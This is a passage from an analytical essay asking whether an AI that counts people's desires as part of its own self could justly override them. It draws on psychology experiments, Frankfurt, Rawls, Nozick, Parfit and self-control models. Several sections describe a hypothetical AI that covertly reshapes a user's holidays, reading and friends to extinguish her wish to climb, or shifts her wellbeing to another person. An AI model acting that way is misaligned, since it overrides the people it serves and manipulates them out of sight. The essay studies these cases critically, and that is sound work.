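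Vohs then led a second test, with procedures meant to be more faithful to the theory. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reports data from 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Exerting self-control lowered later performance by 0.06 standard deviations. This was not statistically significant, and the data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of the predicted size. When Vohs and colleagues included the participants their original plan had excluded, the effect rose to 0.08 and became significant, and it seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue. An effect this small would explain little of what happens to the smoker at ten at night. Resistance may still feel tiring, as it did to the McGill students, but they also felt worn out by temptations they made no effort to resist.

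### Trying not to think about it

Suppression's reputation for backfiring comes largely from one experiment. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked people to say aloud whatever came to mind for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell if they did. They rang it repeatedly, and when they were then asked to think about the bear, they thought about it more than people who had been free to do so from the start.

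Later evidence gives an AI much less practical reason to leave Ana's wants alone than it would have if suppressed wants always came back stronger. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, pooled 31 studies and found a rebound of 0.19 standard deviations after suppression ended. They could not distinguish the rebound from zero after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, reports that in this and earlier meta-analyses, between 18% and 46% of the comparisons showed less of the thought after suppression. Niczyporuk concludes that nobody has convincingly demonstrated a paradoxical effect in healthy people.

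People do have a thought less often while they are actively suppressing it. Wang and colleagues put the difference at 1.38 standard deviations, but this overstates the benefit of suppression, because the comparison group was usually trying to concentrate on the thought. When people also had to do something else, such as memorise a string of digits, they had the thought more often than the comparison group, by 0.34 standard deviations. A busy or stressed person is therefore more likely to have the thoughts he is trying to suppress, whereas an AI with attention to spare would give Ana fewer chances to escape suppression.

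A different kind of experiment makes suppression look better still. Participants learn pairs of words, then see the first word of a pair and try to keep the second out of mind. Later they remember the blocked words less well than words from pairs they learned but did not practise. Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, adapted this method for 120 adults in 16 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants listed feared and neutral future events and chose a cue word for each. Over three days of online training, 61 practised blocking feared events and 59 practised blocking neutral ones. They practised 36 times per event, each time looking at the cue for four seconds and stopping themselves from imagining the event.

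The suppressed fears became less vivid and less upsetting, and participants remembered fewer of their central details. Of the 61 people, only 6 found their suppressed fears more vivid afterwards, and 5 said the same of fears they had left alone. Mental health improved more in the group that had suppressed fears. Three months later the two groups no longer differed on the overall measure, but the people who had suppressed fears were still less depressed than before the training. Those who had been most anxious at the start had kept the largest gains.

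This is good evidence that suppression need not harm the person who does it. But Mamat and Anderson trained people to block frightening images of the future, such as losing a parent, rather than desires they hoped to satisfy. The participants also chose the fears themselves and were glad to be free of them. None of them was in the position of Ana, who would regard losing her interest in climbing as a harm.

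### The methods that work best

Evidence is mixed on the process model's prediction that early intervention is always better, which would mean that people do well to avoid force almost entirely. Some research on studying, money and food favours changing the situation, while other studies find that mental methods work about as well.

Seffen, König and Dohle (2026), in *Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption*, ran a randomised trial with 156 German students who ate meat at least four times a week and wanted to eat less. For three weeks, one group received daily tips about choosing or changing situations, another received tips about attention, reappraisal and willpower, a third received both kinds on alternate days, and a fourth received none. Tips made meat-free meals more likely, and both kinds together did better than one. Every group ate less meat, including the one without tips,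 and was still eating less a month later, but the tips did not reduce the total amount any further. The situational tips had no clear advantage over the others. All the students were told to cut down and kept a food diary, which may explain much of the reduction. The researchers had aimed for 252 participants, so they could have missed a modest difference between the methods.

Motivation may matter more than technique. *Saying "No" to Temptation*, by Milyavskaya, Inzlicht and colleagues, reports that people who pursued a goal because they wanted it did better chiefly because they felt less tempted, not because they exerted more self-control.

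People therefore often use force against their own desires, and it often works in the moment, but other methods frequently serve them better over months. An AI that learned from successful self-control would rely less on holding people back and more on changing their surroundings and routines and giving them reasons. It might also learn from the psychiatrist George Ainslie, who describes self-control as bargaining between a person's present and future selves, or from Internal Family Systems, a psychotherapy in which people listen to their troublesome parts.

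This makes the argument from self-control less violent but not much more reassuring. Avoiding temptation is gentler than suppressing a craving because it spares the person a struggle. When an AI does it to Ana, it also spares the AI her objections. She would know if somebody physically stopped her at the foot of a cliff, but she might never notice that the AI had been choosing her holidays, reading and friends so that she no longer thought of going.

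### Desires that people disown

A smoker who fights a craving often speaks of it as something that came over him. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt took this way of talking seriously, and argued in the 1970s that a desire can occur in someone's mind without being fully his own. His best-known example is an addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he sides with the desire to abstain. This makes that desire more truly his own and withdraws him from the other, so if he gives in, he can sensibly claim that a force other than his own moved him.

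Frankfurt contrasted this with a milder sort of conflict. Someone who wants to see a film and go to a concert on the same evening may prefer the concert, but if it sells out he will happily see the film instead. Someone who wants to congratulate an acquaintance may also notice a spiteful wish to hurt him. If he misses his chance to congratulate the man, he won't hurt him as the next best thing, because the spiteful wish has no place in his order of preferences.

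An AI could treat Ana's wish to climb in either of these ways. If it ranked the wish below her safety, the wish would still count for something, and the AI would look for ways to satisfy it, perhaps by finding her a partner and a rope. If it fought the wish as the addict fights his craving, then on Frankfurt's account it would be treating the wish as external to itself. But premise 1 places her wish inside the AI's self, and premise 3 bases the AI's permission to act on that, so by disowning the wish the AI would give up the basis for its claimed right to override her.

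The dilemma is a bigger problem for the proposal to widen the self-boundary than for the argument against it. Morse hoped that harming other living things would feel to the AI like harming itself. But the addict doesn't feel that way about his craving, and would be glad to be rid of it. If an AI comes to regard the wants it fights as foreign, inclusion may stop protecting people when they disagree with it, which is when they most need protection.

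A defender of the proposal can reply that disowning a wish is different from disowning the person who has it. The addict turns against his craving and still takes care of his body. Similarly, the AI could reject Ana's wish to climb and still care about her health, her friendships and her work. This seems right for a passing wish. It is less convincing if climbing has shaped most of her adult life, and even less so if she fights back, because the AI would then have to work against her plans, her skills and her friends as well. Each one it opposed would leave less of Ana that it still treated as part of itself.

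One can also reject Frankfurt's account and hold that a desire remains a person's own whatever he thinks of it. A man with a bad temper may insist that his outbursts aren't really him, and his family may reasonably disagree. On this view, the AI could fight Ana's wish without expelling it from the self, and the argument from self-control would avoid the dilemma. But an agent decides for itself what counts as part of it. Even if the man is wrong to disown his temper, doing so affects how he treats it, and an AI that made the same mistake about Ana would stop protecting what it had disowned.

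Eigenism is less vulnerable to this problem than the other proposals, because an argument about climbing would not erase the memories Ana shares with the AI. While they disagreed, she would count as much in its calculations as before, but she would still have no veto.

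## Why people may do to themselves what they may not do to others

If Ana gave up climbing, for a good reason, a bad one or none, most people would think it was up to her. They would judge it very differently if somebody else made her give it up. Premise 3 explains the difference by saying that the desire to climb is her own, so she needs nobody's consent to thwart it. If that explanation is right, an AI that counted her desires as its own could claim the same freedom.

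### The self-other asymmetry

In common morality, I may give up a large good to give you a smaller one, but I may not take a large good from you to give somebody else a smaller one. Philosophers call this the self-other asymmetry. Michael Stocker in 1976 and Michael Slote in 1984 used it to argue against consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong.

Sider (1993), in *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice*, illustrates this asymmetry with two cases. In the first, Gallant can go to the cinema, where he would get five units of pleasure, or stay at home and get none. He doesn't feel like going, so he stays at home, which may be silly but isn't immoral. In the second, Gallant would love to go but has no ticket. Goofus has one that only Gallant can use, and tears it up out of spite. Gallant again misses five units of pleasure and nobody else is affected, but Goofus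 has done wrong.

Sider changes the first case to test whether the difference lies in what Gallant wants. In the new version, Gallant badly wants to see the film but stays at home anyway. This is odd, but it still seems to be his own business.

Sider solves this by scoring each act twice, once by the total good it does and once by the good it does to everyone except the agent. An act is wrong only if some alternative beats it on both scores. Gallant may stay at home because doing so scores worse on total good but ties on good to others. Goofus's act is wrong because it scores worse on both. Under this rule I may also refuse to suffer great pain to spare you a minor inconvenience, because refusing does more total good.

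The results are alarming if an agent can move its self-boundary. Suppose an AI holds Ana's cinema ticket and can either keep it or tear it up. If Ana counts as someone else, tearing up the ticket does worse on both scores, so it is wrong. If the AI counts her as part of itself, it leaves her out of the second score. The two options then tie on that score, so the AI is permitted to tear up the ticket. If it also counts Ben as part of itself, it is permitted to shift any burden from one to the other, or to harm both for no benefit, as long as no one else is worse off.

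Sider wrote the rule for persons and would presumably not let an agent decide in this way what counts as part of itself. But then he needs a reason why Ana is not part of the AI for moral purposes, and that reason has to come from whatever explains why people may do to themselves what they may not do to others.

People outside the boundary would also be at risk. *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy* describes a companion permission to favour oneself. You may keep your arms even if losing them would save a stranger's life, but you may not save one stranger's arms instead of another stranger's life. An AI that applied this permission to Ana could save her arms and let an outsider die.

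### Consent and compensation

Consent is the simplest explanation of the asymmetry. Gallant has a claim against anyone who would spoil his evening, and he waives it by choosing to stay at home. Goofus can't waive it for him, because the claim belongs to Gallant.

The other main explanation is compensation. Someone who has a painful knee operation will later walk on the mended knee, so the person who suffers the pain also gets the benefit.

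Neither compensation nor consent explains every case. Gallant gets nothing in return for his dull evening, so compensation can't explain why it is permissible. A toddler with a rotten tooth can't consent to the dentist's drill, but the toddler is the one who will have a healthier mouth, and that is most of the justification a parent needs.

Stocker and Slote argued that consent does not explain the asymmetry. Some philosophers hold that I may not take a large good from you to give someone else a smaller one, even if you agree. This seems too strict for small sacrifices but plausible for large ones. A surgeon should refuse to remove a woman's arm to save a stranger's finger, even if she sincerely offers it. If that is right, an AI would sometimes need more than Ana's agreement to justify imposing a large sacrifice on her.

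A smoker whose AI throws out his cigarettes has not consented, but he will have healthier lungs. The AI can therefore defend itself as a toddler's parent would, by saying that the person it overrides will benefit, but it must then explain why it may treat a protesting adult like a toddler. When the AI instead takes wellbeing from Ana to give Ben more, Ana has not consented and gets nothing in return.

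Unless Ana has authorised the AI in advance to decide for her, its decision cannot waive her claim, just as Goofus's decision could not waive Gallant's. This holds even if the AI says that the self as a whole has agreed. The AI would also be mistaken to say that the self as a whole has been compensated because Ben's gain is larger than Ana's loss. Rawls thought that utilitarians make much the same mistake.

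### Pain now for health later

Suppose a course of injections would give Ana a month of pain, which lowers her wellbeing by 10 points, and then ten years of good knees, which raise it by 15. It would be sensible for her to have the injections. Now suppose the treatment instead uses cells from Ana's marrow to treat Ben, so she has the month of pain and he has the good knees. The net gain is still 5 points. The eigenist equation gives the two trades the same score if Ana and Ben are equally connected to the AI.

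In section 5 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that it is rational for one person to accept a loss now for a greater gain later, and that classical utilitarians extend this principle to a whole society, accepting a loss to some people for a greater gain to others. They do this by imagining an impartial spectator so sympathetic that he experiences everyone's desires as his own and weighs them as one person weighs his various wants. How people share the total then matters only indirectly, as does how one man spreads his satisfactions over his life. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

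In *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, Moran (2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls describes the result as "the conflation of all desires into one system of desire". This closely resembles premise 1. Rawls's spectator was only a device for thinking about justice, but an AI that classed everybody's wants as desires within itself would be a working version of him. Rawls also remarked that someone who loves several people doesn't know what to do when their interests clash, as long as he treats them as separate persons. The spectator doesn't have this difficulty, because he has already merged them, and the AI wouldn't either.

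Robert Nozick drew a stricter conclusion from the same idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). When someone has an operation for the sake of her later health, the same person loses and gains. When a state sacrifices one citizen for another, Nozick argued, it uses one person for another's benefit, because there is no larger social entity that makes the sacrifice for its own good. He held that the state may not force citizens to help each other or forbid them things for their own good.

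Rawls objected to trades that take from one person to benefit another. His objection doesn't protect a smoker from being forced to quit, because the same person loses the cigarettes and gets the health benefits. Nozick's second prohibition does protect the smoker, because it rests on a person's right not to be forced, whoever benefits.

An AI with a widened self-boundary might believe it is the larger entity that Nozick said did not exist. Suppose it is right, and it really does lose when Ana loses and gain when Ben gains. The AI is then better off overall, but Ana has still had a month of pain for the sake of someone else's knees, and the AI's gain does not compensate her.

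Thomas Nagel replied to Nozick, in the collection *Reading Nozick* (1981), that one can defend trades between people without "the silly idea of a social entity". Most people already think it worse for ten people to suffer a harm than for one person to suffer a similar harm. This is a good reply to Nozick, and it would justify some of the trades an AI might want to make, but only as trades between separate people. An AI that relied on it would have to justify a trade to Ana as a legislator would justify a tax to a taxpayer, and counting her as part of itself would not strengthen that justification.

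### If identity matters less

Rawls and Nozick both assume that the distinction between one life and another has great moral importance. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is less important than people suppose. In his view, a person's survival consists of links between earlier and later mental states, such as memories, intentions and traits of character. These links come in degrees, and there is no further fact about identity beyond them.

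Parfit imagined imposing a hardship on a child to benefit either the same child in adult life or the child's younger brother. Most people think the first case can't be unfair, because the same person gets the hardship and the benefit. But if the links between the child and the adult are weak, the adult's benefit may not fully make up for what the child went through, and principles of fairness might then apply within a single life. Alternatively, one might conclude that if the boundaries between lives are less deep, fairness between people matters less and the total of benefits and burdens matters more.

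If fairness applies within a life, premise 3 is doubtful, because people would need to justify some of what they do even to themselves. Schelling's cold boy, who woke under one blanket too few, would have a real complaint against the warm boy he had been when he left the other blanket off. If fairness matters less everywhere, the AI's trade between Ana and Ben becomes easier for anybody to defend, including an AI that regards both of them as strangers, so this doesn't support premise 3 either.

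Parfit's account also gives an AI little reason to see Ana as itself. Her life over the next ten years will develop from her present memories and plans, while she and the AI live side by side and share at most a history. *The Separateness of Persons* (1986), a Princeton dissertation, argues more simply that people are numerically different persons and subjects, and that moral theory can largely do without a metaphysical account of what that difference consists of. This seems right about Ana and Ben, since either can be in pain while the other feels fine, and either can object.

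### The friend as another self

Aristotle called a friend "another oneself", and people sometimes speak of a friend's success as their own. The philosopher David Brink takes this idea literally enough to treat friendship as an extension of self-interest. He explains why in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in a discussion of a collection of essays by Jennifer Whiting, who disagrees with him.

Brink begins with an imaginary case in which Tom's whole psychology passes to two people, Dick and Harry. Tom can't be identical to both, but his interests seem to continue in each of them. Friends have a weaker version of the same relation, because they share experiences, talk things over and shape each other's minds. On Brink's view, a friend's good therefore becomes part of one's own. Hendrycks's idea of a shared pattern of memories and values is similar.

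Whiting (2016), in *First, Second, and Other Selves*, proposes understanding self-concern through friendship instead. A good person loves a friend for the friend's good character, and should love her own future self for the same reason. Whiting thinks that starting from the self encourages a "colonial" attitude to friends, as though their lives were territory to annex. She also thinks some readiness to distrust one's friends and oneself is healthy.

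How an AI treats Ana could depend heavily on whether it starts from how it handles its own inclinations or from how a good friend would treat her. In the first case, it may use its methods of self-discipline on her. In the second, it will ask what she wants, argue with her when it disagrees, and usually accept her answer. If it then treated itself the same way, it would become more patient with its own inclinations and no more likely to discipline hers.

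Brink denies that his view is colonial, because one can value a friend's good for its own sake even though it is also part of one's own. Valuing Ana's good in this way would stop an AI from treating her as a mere tool, but not from deciding what was good for her. Brink also raises a serious objection to Whiting's view. If good character is what makes a friend worth caring about, there seems to be reason to replace her with a more virtuous stranger. Brink suggests that their shared history might give friends a special reason to care about each other that doesn't depend on self-interest. An AI could care about Ana because of their years together, without thinking that her life was part of its own.

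Moran goes further and rejects the idea that love creates "one (larger) life". A parent is happier when their child is happy, but this stake in the child's fortunes is frightening as well as rewarding because the child has a separate life. Moran writes that "one cannot live their lives for them", which parents find hard to learn, particularly as their children grow up.

Moran also distinguishes who has a desire from what the desire is for. If I want you to be happy, that desire is mine, but having it does not make your desires mine. So an AI could want what is good for Ana, as Morse hopes, without meeting premise 1.

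Benevolence toward Ana even depends on her having wants of her own. If she said only that she wanted her life to go well, a friend who hoped to help wouldn't know where to begin. Moran borrows a related point from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that when someone looks at another person's life from outside and sees only her wellbeing, all her aims can look self-interested. Ana climbs because she loves rock faces, but an AI concerned with her wellbeing may see climbing as one source of satisfaction among several. It would then be willing to replace climbing with something safer that satisfied her as much, as if she had climbed for the satisfaction.

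A person who loves somebody else can also be refused. Moran points out that nobody can have an unrequited love for himself, since loving and being loved would be the same fact. If the lover could produce the other person's response by his own efforts, it would no longer be what he wanted. An AI that reshaped Ana until she was grateful for its care would have produced her gratitude in this way. It could rule out her refusal only by removing what made her acceptance worth having.

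### What people charge for a shock

Experiments with electric shocks offer some evidence of how people weigh their own pain against that of others. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, asked volunteers to trade money against pain. In the version with 80 pairs of adults, one member of each pair, the decider, made 150 to 160 choices between options such as 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. The shocks would go to the decider in half of the choices and to the other member, a stranger, in the rest, but the decider always got the money. The choices were secret, and the researchers carried out one of them at the end.

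In an experiment described in Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, people choosing between money and electric shocks gave up an average of 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p to spare another person. They wanted 30p to add a shock for themselves and 50p to add one for the other person. They also took longer over choices that might hurt the other person.

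These prices suggest that the receiver would be worse off if the decider counted him as part of himself. A decider who began to price the receiver's pain as he priced his own would give him extra shocks for 30p each instead of 50p. These deciders were less careful with themselves than with strangers, whereas Morse relied on self-concern to protect other living things.

The deciders were not selfless in general. When they could give some of their winnings to charity at the end of the study, they gave an average of 20%. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, found a clearer limit to selflessness by adding cases in which the participant took the shock and a stranger got the money. They gave 63 people the same 100 offers of up to $2 and a shock of varying strength, under four arrangements of who got the money and who got the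 shock. As in the earlier study, participants accepted fewer offers when the stranger got the shock and they got the money than when they got both. But they accepted the fewest when they got the shock and the stranger got the money, so they were more willing to hurt a stranger for their own profit than to be hurt for the stranger's. This fits a morality that permits people to sacrifice themselves but doesn't require it.

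In the remaining arrangement, the stranger received both the shock and the money. Participants accepted fewer of these offers than they accepted for themselves, although the rate of pay was the same. Compensation was therefore not enough to make them treat the stranger's pain like their own. They may have felt that the decision wasn't theirs to make or, as Volz and colleagues suggest, they may have been unsure how much the shock would hurt. An AI that knew Ana extremely well would be less uncertain about how much something would hurt her, and might therefore be less cautious.

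The extra concern for strangers also depends on how people see the choice. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, Zhang, Ni and Li (2025) had 80 participants choose between more and less painful options. The pain went either to the participant or to someone else, and the more painful option brought the participant a larger gain or a smaller loss. People spared others more than themselves when they stood to gain, but not when they were trying to avoid a loss. *Social redistribution of pain and money* suggests that people may be specifically reluctant to profit from somebody else's pain. If this reluctance explains most of the effect, it would do little to restrain an AI that overrode Ana for the good of a larger self and did not see itself as profiting.

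All these recipients were strangers, and nobody tried to change whom the participants counted as part of themselves. *Social discounting of pain* (Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) is more relevant because it varied how close the other person was to the participant. The researchers asked 67 people online to imagine a treatment that would protect them from dementia but required a painful injection into either their own bone marrow or a donor's. Participants cared more about the pain of people very close to them than about their own, and this extra concern fell steeply with social distance.

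Among humans, then, closeness seems to make people more reluctant to cause someone pain, rather than as willing as they are to hurt themselves. This is modest evidence against the idea that an agent who grows closer to someone will start to treat her as it treats its own impulses. But the pain was imaginary, and feeling close to someone isn't the same as counting her as part of oneself. A father who would never take money to cause his daughter pain might still search her room and throw out her cigarettes.

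### Duties to oneself

If people have duties to themselves, then owning a desire or a body doesn't permit them to do whatever they like with it. Immanuel Kant thought there were many such duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant on What We Owe to Ourselves* lists, among others, duties not to kill oneself, mutilate one's body for cash, drink or eat too much, or be servile.

The idea of a duty to oneself has a well-known difficulty. If I owe you five dollars, you can let me off, but if I owed the money to myself, I could let myself off whenever I liked, and it is hard to see how such a debt could bind me. The philosopher Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that, for this reason, nobody has duties to himself. He reasoned that a duty to someone gives that person a right, that anyone who has a right can release the other party, and that nobody can release himself from a duty. He took ordinary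 talk of owing things to oneself as an emphatic way of saying that one is entitled to do something and would be foolish not to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* describes two ways to resist Singer's argument. Followers of Kant usually say that nobody can waive duties to oneself, because these duties come from something one can't switch off, such as one's capacity for free choice. If an AI had duties of this kind, counting Ana as part of itself wouldn't entitle it to humiliate or mutilate her.

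But unwaivable duties could also make the AI more intrusive. Kant's duties to oneself include developing one's talents and moderating one's appetites, and his ban on suicide applies even when someone hopes to save others by dying. He also held that people should aim at their own perfection but at the happiness of others. If the AI began to count Ana as part of itself and followed this division, its task would change from making her happy to improving her. It might then think it had a duty to stop her from risking her life for pleasure.

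Paul Schofield bases duties to oneself on the different points of view a person occupies over a lifetime. A man who smokes heavily at 25 may have lung cancer at 60, and at 60 he could fairly demand that his younger self have smoked less. The young man can't waive the demand, because he doesn't yet occupy the point of view it comes from. Critics reply that this would forbid too much, since it seems acceptable to take a drug that cures a serious illness today and causes moderately bad side effects years later.

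On Schofield's view, an AI that throws out the smoker's cigarettes could say it speaks for his older self. That would be a serious argument, but it treats the older man as someone with a claim, and the AI as at most his representative. It also doesn't help justify the trade between Ana and Ben, because Ana will never be glad to have had the pain unless she comes to care about Ben's knees.

Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, rejects Singer's claim that people cannot release themselves from duties to themselves. He argues that people have the same basic rights against themselves as against anyone else, but that these rights are very hard to violate. If I choose to hit myself on the head, my choice authorises the blow, much as my consent would authorise someone else to hit me. Schofield objects that a duty I can escape just by deciding to break it is hardly a duty. Muñoz replies that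 the right still matters, because it explains why I may refuse to give up a kidney even when giving it would do more good than harm.

Others think it is harder to release oneself from a duty. In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab argues that duties to one's present self can bind even though one can waive them. Someone who skips the gym to finish a philosophy paper may have decided as a philosopher without releasing himself as an athlete. Yuliya Kanygina holds that a decision made in weakness or confusion doesn't count as a release. In her example, a diabetic who knows the risk talks herself into eating a piece of cake, and later feels guilty with good reason. Consent from another person has to be informed and voluntary, so it would be strange if releasing oneself required much less.

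If Muñoz is right, premise 3 is wrong about why people may override themselves. The smoker may throw away his own cigarettes because he is the person with the right to object, and he agreed by deciding to do it. Ana has the same rights whether or not an AI counts her as part of itself, and the AI's decision doesn't waive them. The smoker's craving hasn't agreed to anything either, but it probably has no rights to waive, unless the parts of a mind are more like people than they seem.

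## Models of the mind as many agents

A multi-agent model of mind explains a person's behaviour by several inner parts, each with its own aims. If the mind does contain several agents, a smoker who fights his craving already treats one of them as an AI might treat him. He might govern the craving as an employer governs a clerk, or he might have to negotiate with it, and an AI that copied him would learn something different in each case. Economists, psychologists and therapists have built models of both kinds.

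### What an inner agent is

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many agents, each too simple to have a mind of its own. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder turns on other agents that find a block, grasp it and put it on the tower. Builder itself only turns other agents on and off, so only the whole group can build anything. Some agents compete, such as Builder and Wrecker, which works toward knocking the tower down. If the two stay in conflict for too long, the agent above them that favours play weakens relative to its own rivals, and the child wanders off to eat.

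Minsky also asked why people can't order themselves to keep working when they are tired. In his example, a man stays awake by imagining that a rival is about to solve the problem first. The part of him that wants to work can't switch off sleepiness, so it stirs up anger, which can. Minsky thought there was a good reason people lack this direct control, since a person who could turn off hunger at will might starve.

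On this account, the smoker who outwits his craving doesn't overrule anyone, because the agents involved are too simple to be wronged. But impulses are also protected, because the rest of the mind can distract them or use one against another but can't get rid of them.

Other theorists mean different things by an inner agent. Economists who write about planners and doers use it as a modelling device and claim only that people behave as if they had two sets of preferences. Richard Schwartz, who founded Internal Family Systems therapy, thinks the mind's parts are real personalities that one can talk to.

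### A planner and its doers

Standard economics, in which nobody gains by having fewer options, doesn't easily explain why Americans used to pay into Christmas clubs, savings schemes that for many years paid no interest. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) explained such behaviour by treating a person as an organisation with a planner and many doers, one doer for each period of life. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) listed the model among Thaler's contributions when he won the Nobel memorial prize in economics.

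Each doer controls spending in its own period and cares about nothing else. Its satisfaction, Z, rises with the amount it spends, x. The planner spends nothing itself, and ranks whole lives by a function P of all the doers' satisfactions. With a lifetime income of Y and n periods, the planner would like to

maximise P(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₙ) subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ Y

The planner can't simply carry out its plan, because the doers make the spending decisions. Without restraint, the first doer would borrow against all future income and spend everything, leaving nothing for the others.

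Shefrin and Thaler give the planner two ways to influence a doer. It can impose a rule that limits the doer's options, such as a ban on borrowing or an annuity that pays a fixed sum each period. It can also leave the doer free to choose but change its incentives, for instance by making it feel guilty about spending. Guilt lowers the doer's satisfaction because the doer spends less and enjoys each pound less. The planner adds guilt until the loss in one doer's satisfaction equals the gain to later doers.

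A small example shows how much better a rule can work than guilt. Suppose there is £100 to spend over two periods, each doer's satisfaction is the square root of what it spends, and the planner adds the two together. Without any control, the first doer spends everything and the total is 10. If guilt reduces satisfaction in proportion to spending, the planner does best by making the first doer guilty enough to stop at £20. The first doer loses half the satisfaction it gets from that £20, but the second has £80 to spend, so the total rises to about 11.2. A rule that gives each doer £50 raises the total to 14.1 without any guilt.

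This closely fits the argument from self-control. The planner's function determines what should happen, and it includes each doer's satisfaction but not the doer's refusal. The eigenist sum S, which adds up everyone's wellbeing weighted by connectedness, is one possible P, with Ana as one of the doers. An AI that learned to govern this way would also prefer blocking her to pressing her, since blocking by a rule achieves more for the planner and spares the doer the guilt that pressing causes.

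People don't rely on rules alone, partly because the future is uncertain and a rule may forbid something they turn out to need. Shefrin and Thaler add that strict rules usually require outside help, which may be expensive or unavailable. Ulysses, for example, needed a crew to tie him to the mast. An AI that runs the smoker's household could provide this help at almost no cost.

However, the planner's authority depends on the person regarding the doer's preference as a bias. Shefrin and Thaler describe a man who prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner time. If he shops at three, the fact that his taste will change gives him no reason to buy fish. Another man orders too much whenever he is hungry and can smell the kitchen. He regards that appetite as a bias, so it makes sense for him to phone in his order in advance. The smoker who wants to quit is like the second man. Ana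 is not, because she has no misgivings about climbing, so an AI that treated her as a doer would have to supply the planner's judgement itself.

In Shefrin and Thaler's comparison with a firm, a bank owner hires a loan officer as skilled as himself. The officer doesn't keep the profits and may become careless, so the owner might stop him from interviewing applicants and make him rely on a computer score. The owner can also check a sample of decisions or offer him a share of the profits. The argument leaves out the fact that the officer took the job and can leave it. The management techniques carry over from the firm to the mind without the employment contract that makes them acceptable.

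Even here the doers have some leverage, because in the model the current doer has to adopt the rule. Shefrin and Thaler suggest that this is why some Christmas clubs gave new members a free gift, and why the army has paid bonuses for enlisting. They also think a rule is easier to enforce if the doer finds it reasonable. The planner therefore has to win some cooperation from the doers it governs, through rewards or reasonable rules.

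### What control costs

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, put a price on the ruler's power. A patient long-run self faces a succession of short-run selves, each of which acts in a single period and cares only about that period. The long-run self moves first and chooses how much self-control to exert, which changes what the short-run self wants and lowers the utility of both. The short-run self then does whatever it likes best. In the simplest version the cost of control is

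C = g × (utility of the most tempting option − utility of the option chosen)

where g measures how hard self-control is for this person.

Suppose an evening with a cigarette is worth 10 to the smoker's short-run self and an evening without one is worth 4. If g is 0.5, abstaining means losing 6 units of pleasure and making an effort equivalent to losing another 3. He will abstain only if the benefit to his later selves is worth more than 9 to him now. If it is worth 8, he smokes, although he would have abstained if self-control took no effort.

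An AI that can cancel a cigarette order without effort has a g close to zero. Even if it weighed his pleasure and his health exactly as he does, it would stop him on evenings when he would have let himself smoke. People give in to many of their desires because resisting them isn't worth the effort, so an AI that could override those desires effortlessly would override more of them.

Fudenberg and Levine work out a similar result for saving. Suppose someone lives off his wealth, gets utility equal to the logarithm of what he spends, and discounts each period by a factor δ. He then saves a share

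δ / (1 + g(1 − δ))

of his wealth each period. With δ at 0.9 he would save 90% if self-control were free, but with g at 1 he saves about 82%, so the short-run selves get to spend 18% instead of 10%. The extra 8% comes entirely from the cost of overruling them.

The long-run self can sometimes avoid the effort of self-control by acting before the short-run self is tempted. Fudenberg and Levine imagine a person who stops at a bank before going to a nightclub. There is nothing to buy at the bank, so the short-run self doesn't care how much cash he withdraws. He takes only what he means to spend, and at the nightclub he spends all of it without any struggle. He saves the full 90%. An AI could do the same with Ana by rearranging her summer in January, when her mind is on other things.

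The dual-self model is gentler than the planner-doer model in one respect, because its long-run self has no tastes of its own. It values each evening just as the short-run self does and differs only in caring about all the evenings to come, so it governs the short-run selves purely for their collective benefit. But if we take the selves literally as separate agents, tonight's self gives up a pleasure so that others can breathe easily after it is gone. That puts it in much the same position as Ana when the AI takes wellbeing from her to give Ben more.

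The cost of self-control is also the least settled part of the theory. Fudenberg and Levine think it may rise faster than temptation, because people find it harder to resist when their minds are busy. In *Timing and Self-Control* (2012), they found that the usual version, with completely short-sighted selves, depends too much on when decisions fall, since merely inserting periods in which nobody does anything could change its predictions. They fixed this by making the short-run selves care a little about the future, and they added a mental resource that makes control harder after recent use. The large test of ego depletion led by Kathleen Vohs found an effect close to zero, which gives little support for that resource.

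### A truce between successive selves

In Ainslie's theory, a person at one moment has to deal with the same person at later moments, and no self rules the others. A review of his 2001 book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his conception of the will as "a bargaining situation" among interests that only partly cooperate.

The theory starts from how people value rewards they have to wait for. Economists traditionally assume that a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay. As *It will be worth it, in the end* recounts, Ainslie noticed that animals, like humans, tend to prefer the larger of two rewards when both are some way off and the smaller one when it is close. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, describes this pattern with a hyperbolic curve:

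V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the reward's value if received immediately, D is the delay, and k measures the person's impatience. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, a study of cigarette smokers, gives an example with k at 0.003. A person with that k values $900 in a year at about $430 today, so he would rather have $450 now.

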